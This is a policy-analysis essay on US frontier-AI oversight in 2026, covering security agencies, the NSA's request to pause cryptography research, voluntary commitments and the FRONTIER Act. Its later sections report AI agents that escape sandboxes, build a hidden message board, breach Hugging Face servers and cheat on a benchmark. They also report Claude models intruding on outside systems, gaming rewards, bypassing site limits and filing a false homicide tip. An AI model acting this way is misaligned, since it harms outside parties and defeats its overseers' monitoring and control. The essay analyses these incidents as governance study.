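Officials focused on security tend to notice dangers that involve an attacker. The June order's threshold is based on hacking ability, and the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* describes the 30 days of early access as time for officials to find and address cybersecurity threats. Lutnick's instructions to CAISI added biological and chemical weapons, and his letter to Anthropic dealt with foreign access. Each case involves a plausible enemy and a problem that an agency already works on.

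A model could escape its developer's control without an enemy's involvement. A chatbot that encourages a depressed teenager to self-harm hurts one user at a time, and intelligence agencies have no reason to look for it. Courts and consumer-protection officials may be better placed to deal with that harm, so a security programme can reasonably ignore it. But the federal government has no other programme for testing frontier models, so its testers have little reason to look for risks that the security agencies leave out.

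The list could have been broader. Biden used a national-defence statute to require reports from AI developers, and still named loss of human control as one of three dangers. The full title of his administration's *National Security Memorandum on AI* mentions both national security objectives and "safety, security, and trustworthiness".

The Accord expands the list again with its promises on alignment and unintended hacking. Mascellino connects the wording on hacking with the signatories' own incidents, including four in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation. Security officials could easily treat those incidents as security matters, because they were break-ins even though nobody had ordered them. They might find it harder to see a threat in a model that misled its developers about its work. The promise on alignment covers that case too, but the companies and their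 auditors will check whether it is kept.

### The case for putting security agencies in charge

The argument for the security approach has a fairly simple structure:

1. The gravest risks from frontier AI are risks to national security.
2. Security agencies have the expertise and the classified knowledge to judge those risks.
3. The government's security powers already exist and work quickly.
4. So security agencies should take the lead.

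There is good evidence that the security risks are grave. In June 2026 intelligence agencies jointly warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be only months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. But it doesn't follow that the risks left out are smaller. Loss of control seems to be a security risk too, since a model that broke loose might do as much damage as an enemy. Classified hacking benchmarks measure what a model can do when asked, so agencies would need quite different experiments to learn what it does on its own.

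VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models and handle an encryption crisis. This is easy to believe about encryption but seems overstated about red-teaming, because CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and impressed Altman. Classified knowledge does help with red-teaming, because a tester who knows what foreign hackers can already do can better judge how much a model would add.

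Intervening on national security grounds involves secrecy, which prevents outsiders from checking the agencies' judgement. After the Fable 5 shutdown, an independent expert could dispute the government's view of the jailbreak only because Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but he names no models and says it is unclear why officials keep it quiet. He may be counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 among these models. If he also means models the public has never heard of, the White House was wrong when it said in July that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

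National security powers let the government act quickly. Lutnick's letter took two models off the market in less than five hours. But the letter relied on a law about keeping technology from foreigners, and the Pentagon used a power meant for possible saboteurs in a dispute over contract terms. Neither law defines a safe model, so developers cannot learn from either one what would satisfy officials. Laws written for safety can also allow fast action. Aviation regulators, for example, can ground a type of aircraft at very short notice.

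### Policing a capability while wanting to use it

An agency that wants to use a dangerous capability may not police it impartially. It might hold a model back to keep the capability scarce, or be lenient with a model it hopes to use itself. The White House order commits the government to hardening computer systems against attack and, in the same sentence, to cultivating "America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities". The administration also opposed wider access to Mythos, reportedly in part because officials wanted enough computing power left for their own use.

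The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how officials use models that developers submit for review. Those limits would belong in the unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agency may use a model during the 30 days to look for flaws to exploit for its own operations.

The government has faced this conflict before with ordinary software flaws. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, several agencies weigh whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. The process has critics, but it at least includes agencies with a defensive mission in the decision. It is unclear whether the process would apply to a mathematical weakness that a private company's model had found.

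### The request to pause cryptography research

That question became a practical one in December 2026. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, for example, is secure only as long as nobody can efficiently factor the product of two large prime numbers. NIST has approved newer, post-quantum standards that use different problems and should also withstand quantum computers.

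In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed or denied the request.

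Four days later, Reuters reported more detail in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Its two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Google's research had stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei had written a day earlier that it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 30 November, Anthropic published new results on lattice-based encryption, one of the foundations of the post-quantum standards. If it had been pausing since October, the pause either did not cover that work or began after the work was done.

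Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December that neither announces nor denies a pause. They say each company found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

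The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The government's account was less consistent. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may both be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. But the companies' statement names no affected algorithm, so outside cryptographers have little information to work with.

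Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people have reason to trust an encryption system only after experts have tried hard to break it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though a pause would not obviously hurt the company.

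*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think controls on this research would damage national security. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old encryption. Green's exception was that AI might undermine all the hard mathematical problems that encryption relies on at once, including those behind the new encryption.

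The joint statement cites Goldwasser's argument with approval, which is striking if both companies had already paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more comfortable with the government's role on a podcast broadcast the next day. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when".

A pause makes sense if the world will replace its encryption before foreign researchers make the same discoveries, and if spies might otherwise steal the results from an American laboratory. If rivals are close behind, a pause achieves much less. Nobody outside the agencies and the companies has the facts to settle this.

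The case for a pause also depends on which systems the researchers are attacking. Defenders already know they should replace the old encryption, so they would mainly learn from further attacks how quickly to do it, while a thief would find those attacks very useful. A pause limited to the old systems therefore looks defensible. Press accounts suggest the request covered all cryptography research, though, and a pause that broad could leave the post-quantum replacements less well tested. Almost everyone is about to depend on those replacements, and flaws are much easier to fix before then.

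The NSA is considering going further. Reuters' sources said its proposals would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do with models in this area, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for contractors who handle official secrets, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of many strong encryption programs, but eventually failed.

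If the NSA saw each finding before anyone else, its conflict of interest would sharpen, because the public would have to trust it to pass on findings it might prefer to keep secret. The NSA breaks other countries' codes, so a weakness in common encryption is valuable to it for as long as people keep using that encryption. Its conduct so far counts against the most suspicious reading of its motives. It publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum standards, which will make the weaknesses less useful for spying. The companies had also told CAISI, which is part of the institute that sets those standards. But new encryption protects only new messages, so anyone who has recorded old ones could still read them after a breakthrough.

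Under the regulation test, the request has a clear safety aim and reached at least two developers, probably three. It has no published standard, known end date or appeal procedure. If Reuters' sources are right, it also had a large effect, because it stopped a line of research and not just the release of a product.

### China as a reason to act and a reason to hold back

Officials have used competition with China to argue both for and against intervention. Lutnick argued for it by citing the risk that Chinese military intelligence, among others, might get hold of Anthropic's models. Intelligence officials similarly feared that China could steal the cryptography findings. Trump argued against intervention in May, when he refused to sign the draft order because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

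The argument against intervening predates the events of 2026. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* is formally titled "Winning the Race". Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating technological primacy as a security imperative lets the administration call any slowing of American AI strategically dangerous.

The two uses are compatible up to a point, because a country can lose a lead by moving slowly or by letting a rival steal its work. Better protection for model weights guards against theft and need not slow developers much. Testing before release takes time, but less than the racing argument implies. While officials examine a finished model, its developer can keep using it internally and train a successor, so a 30-day review delays sales more than research. The cryptography pause did halt research, in a field where the administration feared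 Chinese progress, so officials were evidently willing to give up some speed once they thought the danger was serious enough.

How much the United States can slow AI development without risking its security depends on the size of its lead and on whether China would slow down too. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new public movement, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI. An agreement that included China would weaken Trump's reason for holding back, provided each country could check that the other was complying.

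## Whether developers' safety practice changed

The last question in the regulation test is whether a measure changes what developers do. Frontier developers changed their safety practices in many ways in 2025 and 2026, sometimes at considerable expense. It is harder to show that the US federal government caused these changes, because the companies were also reacting to their own accidents, new laws in California and Europe, and one another.

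### Promises, changes and causes

A company can prove that it kept a safety promise to the government without showing that its practice changed, or that the government caused any change. Suppose a company promises the White House that outside testers will attack its models before release, and a year later it can show that they did. It may have hired outside testers before it made the promise. Even if it hired them only afterwards, it may have done so for another reason.

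Federal pressure is only one possible reason for a developer to change its safety practice. The developer may have already planned the change, or made it in response to an accident of its own or a rival's. State or European law may require it. Lawsuits also add pressure. Duball reports that a class action over the Hugging Face breach accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer-crime statute, and that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Customers can push for stricter or looser safeguards, since a bank might insist on tighter security while a programmer might switch to a model that refuses less often.

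Four kinds of evidence help to separate these causes:

- **Timing.** A change that began before officials acted was not a response to them, unless the company saw the action coming.
- **Fit.** A repair to the exact flaw that officials complained about points to them more clearly than a general improvement does.
- **Comparison.** If officials pressed one developer and its rivals made the same change at the same time, something else probably moved them all.
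- **Persistence.** A practice that ends when the pressure ends probably depended on it.

Internal e-mails and board minutes would be better than any of these, but companies seldom publish them.

### The classifier that ended the Fable 5 ban

The new classifier on Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a change that the government caused, judging by its timing and target. Anthropic built it in the 18 days between Lutnick's export-control letter and the end of the controls, and it targets the one technique that had alarmed officials. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Lutnick as saying his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

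Anthropic might have fixed the flaw anyway, since it routinely updates its classifiers and Amazon had told it about the technique. But it considered the jailbreak minor, so without the government's intervention it would probably have moved more slowly and been less willing to block extra harmless requests. The government therefore probably determined when the fix came and how strict it was, though perhaps not whether there was one.

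How much the fix improved safety is disputed. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may lack the detail an attacker needs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* objects that the classifier leaves the model's abilities intact and does nothing about undiscovered techniques. The objection is fair about this classifier, but Fable 5 also has other defences.

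The 99 percent figure also depends on how often someone can try. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63 percent.

CyberScoop reports that the filter blocks 99.9 percent of attempts, which would cut an attacker's chance of succeeding within a hundred tries to about 10 percent, but Anthropic's announcement gives only "over 99%". The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, and Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse, so a user who tried a hundred times might lose the account first. The calculation mainly shows that a high blocking rate per request protects less against an attacker who keeps trying than against one who tries only a few times.

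Another weakness is that a blocked request may still be answered. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Opus 4.8 reproduced Amazon's results in Anthropic's own tests, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse some of these requests, but if it answers them, the classifier mainly changes which model helps the user.

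Defenders bear part of the burden. Some security professionals were already complaining that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work, and the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic has not said how much more. If the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, even a modest loss to defenders could outweigh the benefit of blocking it. Officials who thought it exposed something more dangerous would weigh this differently, but they have not published their evidence.

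Some of Fable 5's protection had nothing to do with Lutnick's letter. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The export controls came later, so they could not have influenced that decision, but official concern may also have played a part, since Anthropic was already dealing closely with the administration.

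### Flaws that government testers found in 2025

Voluntary testing had earlier led developers to make some changes without a government order. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had found in their systems. Some of the flaws in OpenAI's products could have let an attacker take over an AI agent, a model that acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI said it took no more than one business day to fix the ones CAISI reported. The testers also found ways around Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic said that in one case it redesigned part of its defences instead of patching only that flaw.

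The causal link between testing and repairs is fairly strong, because government testers reported particular flaws and the companies then repaired them. Finding flaws first is most of what a tester can contribute, even if someone else might have found the same ones later. These repairs are the best evidence that voluntary testing can improve safety, and no one had to threaten a developer to get them.

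However, the accounts of these repairs come mainly from the companies and their testers, who all benefit from appearing to cooperate successfully. A developer is also more likely to publicise a flaw it has fixed than one it has left alone. Fast repairs also suggest that the companies agreed with the testers. A harder test of voluntary oversight is how a developer behaves when a fix would be expensive or would delay a launch it cares about.

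### How well companies kept the promises of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether companies had kept the pledges that the Biden White House collected in 2023. They scored the 15 companies that signed that year and Apple, which joined in 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items taken from the text. A company got a point for an item only if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the item described. Two researchers separately scored each company on every item. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

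The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta and Amazon each got 67 percent, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none satisfied all three items. Three satisfied two items and the other two can have satisfied only one each, for 8 of 48 possible points, or 17 percent. The study gives that average in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but the higher figure doesn't fit its other results. The next weakest commitment, to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, averaged 34 percent.

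These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well has some reason not to describe how. Companies have less excuse for not disclosing rewards for outsiders, because rewards work better when people know about them. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

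High scores don't show that the pledges changed what companies did either. Every company reported what its models could do, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since developers advertise their products' abilities anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. The study suggests that the first group's practices already suited the commitments, so the White House may have partly recruited companies that were already doing what it asked.

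One item does suggest that the government influenced practice. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their 2024 agreements with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. They could not have made those agreements if the government had not set up the institute. But they chose to sign, and the other 14 companies did not earn the point even though they had made the same general promise to the White House.

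The 2023 pledges included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, what they did about each commitment and how that differed from what they would have done anyway. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate the difference, but even an exaggerated report would give outsiders something to check.

### The 2026 grades

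The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
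| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D |

Evidence collection ended the day after Trump signed the June executive order, so the grades cannot be used to judge what the order, the export controls or the Accord achieved, but they are useful as a baseline. Of the five main frontier developers, only Meta had improved since the previous edition, and two had got worse. This is not evidence that the administration's lighter approach in 2025 led companies to raise their own standards, though nobody can say how they would have scored under a stricter one.

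The written findings are more informative than the letter grades, since small changes in grade may not reflect changes in practice. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and this edition added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, that could have lowered a company's grade without any change in its conduct. xAI, whose grade fell furthest, also did not answer the institute's survey.

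The Index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Companies also promised to stop in Seoul in 2024, and the Index assesses the Seoul commitments separately, as one of its 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) infers that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

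The Seoul commitments let each company set its own risk thresholds and rewrite them, so these companies did not necessarily break the commitments. This is a weakness, because a promise that a company can revise when it becomes inconvenient is a poor guide to what the company will do in a crisis.

### Changes to the companies' safety frameworks

The frameworks themselves changed several times, and the dates offer some clues about why.

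| Date | Company | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Meta | Published its first framework | The Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Updated its framework | The same summit |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | No obvious legal deadline |
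| August 2025 | xAI | Replaced a draft from February | The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation and expanded its treatment of misalignment | SB 53 became law later that month |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Weakened its promise to pause, in version 3.0 | SB 53 had been in force since January |

The cluster of frameworks published in February 2025 suggests that a voluntary pledge with a deadline can get companies to publish documents. The effect varied by company. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, months before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt it. Meta published its first only days before the deadline.

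Legal requirements explain the later additions at least as well as federal persuasion does. The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A developer that must soon publish a framework under SB 53, and follow it, has an obvious reason to revise its existing one. The Trump administration spent the same period trying to override state AI laws, so any credit for these changes belongs mostly to California and the EU.

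Developers weakened their promises to pause, most likely because of competition, since some of the new conditions explicitly refer to competitors. Neither California nor the EU asked for this change, but SB 53 did not prevent it, because it lets developers weaken their own frameworks. The frameworks became longer and more detailed, but the companies promised less about pausing, which would be their most burdensome commitment.

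The Index also finds that the documents often don't make clear who can stop a launch. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group, and notes that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. An accident at OpenAI within weeks of the Index's cut-off date showed why it matters who has this authority.

### The Hugging Face breach

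OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company lost control of some of its models. In May 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in many cases, away from one another, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

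On 12 May an agent left a note on that service asking other agents for a missing file. Others replied, and agents began using the service as an improvised message board. They also discovered how to make the service fetch pages from the internet, and shared the method with each other. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next problem did not know how significant it was. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted their tests.

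In one of those tests, ExploitGym, a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have had no solution. The agents seldom gave up. By 8 July they had rebuilt the message board and were online again, looking for answers. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93 percent were among those 198.

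The agents found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and then exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Many had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but had read online that the test also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

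Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security system did not raise an alert until 19 July, and the company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

At almost the same time, the government was testing GPT-5.6 through CAISI during the model's restricted preview. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, a day after the agents had got back online. A different model, for internal use only, was mainly responsible for the breach. Voluntary testing examines models before release, so the testers had no reason to look at that one. Better testers would not have closed this gap, because it lies in the design of the scheme.

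GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part, reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private test data into a public dataset. This does not show that CAISI had misjudged the product, because OpenAI had put its strongest safeguards on the models it sold but not on some of the models it was testing, including these agents. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT set-up made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test.

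OpenAI changed its safety practice substantially afterwards. It locked away the weights of the model that drove the breach, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

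OpenAI attributes these changes to the breach and to the abilities of its next model, Astra. No agency is known to have ordered them. They went much further than anything OpenAI is known to have done at the administration's request in June, when it narrowed a launch and made unspecified changes to GPT-5.6. The breach seems to have changed the company's practice more in six weeks than a year of renewed partnership with CAISI had, though this comparison leaves out any unpublicized improvements made with CAISI's help.

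The breach also drew some outside scrutiny. Three days after OpenAI admitted its involvement, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that calls for a fuller account were growing. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was among those calling for one, so that others could learn from the case. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day.

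OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events fell within that week, and the outside analysis gives the public far more information than CAISI's unpublished tests do. But because OpenAI had invited the investigators, it could decide what they examined. The week it chose excluded the signs its staff had seen in May, and therefore the question of why nobody acted sooner.

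On the day the outside analysis came out, OpenAI announced wider monitoring of its own models. For models in Astra's class, this monitoring applies whenever they use tools. OpenAI may have made this change without government action.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees had also e-mailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. In a passage that Marcus (2026) quotes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

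OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The newspaper saw the messages, so the employees almost certainly raised the concern, but a few e-mails may not show everything the executives considered. OpenAI's own report supports the employees on the central point. In it, the company concedes that it was not running its monitors of models' reasoning on the tests involved, and that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

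The executives' reply is the most direct evidence of how a developer weighed safety against a release date when no outsider was watching. Under a voluntary scheme, the same people who want to launch on time decide how much monitoring to pay for. SB 53 protects some employees who raise catastrophic risks with their managers, but it does not require the managers to act on those risks. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similar weakness at OpenAI, which failed only five items in their study, one of which was empowering its trust and safety teams.

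Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, thinks the company's management should be replaced and complains that the government did nothing to stop it. His complaint about the government is broadly right for this breach, since no federal body is known to have had the employees' warnings or the power to make OpenAI act on them.

### The intrusions by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a testing partner had left the connection open by mistake.

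The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some transcripts it should have included. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR, and then found a fourth intrusion, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

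Anthropic found the fourth case because it was preparing to show its records to someone else, which supports outside review, even when it is voluntary. The company went seven months without knowing about the January intrusion and began to look only after a rival's accident became public. No American official appears to have noticed the intrusion either.

Government testers had an accident too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the British institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute routinely allowed open internet access in its cyber tests at the time, but has since changed that practice. Its expertise and independence from the developer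 did not prevent the mistake, though it did publish a report on the incident.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company did in response. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run and alerts a person. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to cut off internet access by default, check beforehand that each task can be solved, and monitor the model throughout. On a plain reading, the request covers government testers, so a developer was setting safety conditions for the bodies that examine it.

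The same account describes changes that predate the summer's incidents and the June executive order. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. That month it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

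Anthropic says it decided on the April security work itself, because Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers and its own use of AI agents was growing fast. The timing supports this, since the work began in early April, around when the company announced Mythos Preview and before the administration's alarm about the model had become policy. But this is Anthropic's own account, and it makes the company look good. Anthropic also admits that the work overlooked evaluations, especially outside evaluations, where the intrusions happened. A developer following its own plans can spend heavily on safety and still miss something that an outsider with different priorities might have asked about.

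### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, which the company considers much less severe. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

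IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. False evidence in a murder inquiry could do harm even though nobody was hacked, and a test of hacking ability would not detect that harm.

Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. In June it had promised officials prompt reports of significant jailbreaks and misuse, both of which are done by people. Reporting what the model had done by itself went somewhat further than that promise. The company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders have little evidence beyond its own statement that the effects were minimal.

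The disclosure is a good example of what voluntary oversight can achieve. SB 53 would probably not have required it, since most of that law's reportable incidents involve death or injury. But the report came after the actions, and a less candid company could have kept quiet. When reporting is voluntary, the public learns most about the developers that choose to report, which makes them look worse than rivals that have searched less thoroughly for problems.

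*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS reports that the episodes prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. The directive may have caused the restriction if it came first, but not if Anthropic had already decided on the restriction when it briefed officials. Either way, both Anthropic and the White House were responding to something Claude had already done.

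## Whether executive arrangements can stand in for legislation

By autumn 2026 the executive branch had testing agreements with most of the leading developers and pledges from six companies, and it had forced a model off the market. Some people in Washington thought this left Congress with little urgent work to do. Nobody in the administration has published the argument in full, but it would need five premises:

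1. The arrangements reach the developers and the risks that matter.
2. Companies keep their promises without the threat of penalties.
3. The executive can act fast when they do not.
4. A statute would soon be obsolete.
5. The arrangements will outlast one administration.

If all five hold, Congress can leave frontier AI to the president and the companies.

Trump has been the most direct about trusting the companies. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that when he was asked on the day of the Accord why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' promise of "robust internal controls" and said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to any bill.

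David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to statutes, but he was also wary of voluntary testing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how he phoned Trump on the morning of 21 May, hours before the planned signing of the executive order, and "derailed it", in one official's words. He reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Anyone who thinks voluntary testing can replace a law therefore cannot easily cite him in support.

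### The FRONTIER Act

Whether the arrangements are good enough depends partly on what Congress might pass instead. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It grew out of their 269-page June draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours.

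The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers into three tiers, and each tier would also carry the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model's risks by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
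| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Retain a government-licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the evaluators. An evaluator would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. California's SB 53 contains no such benchmark, but this one is loose. If it were taken literally, a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected cost of $10 billion, would pass if its expected benefits were worth $11 billion.

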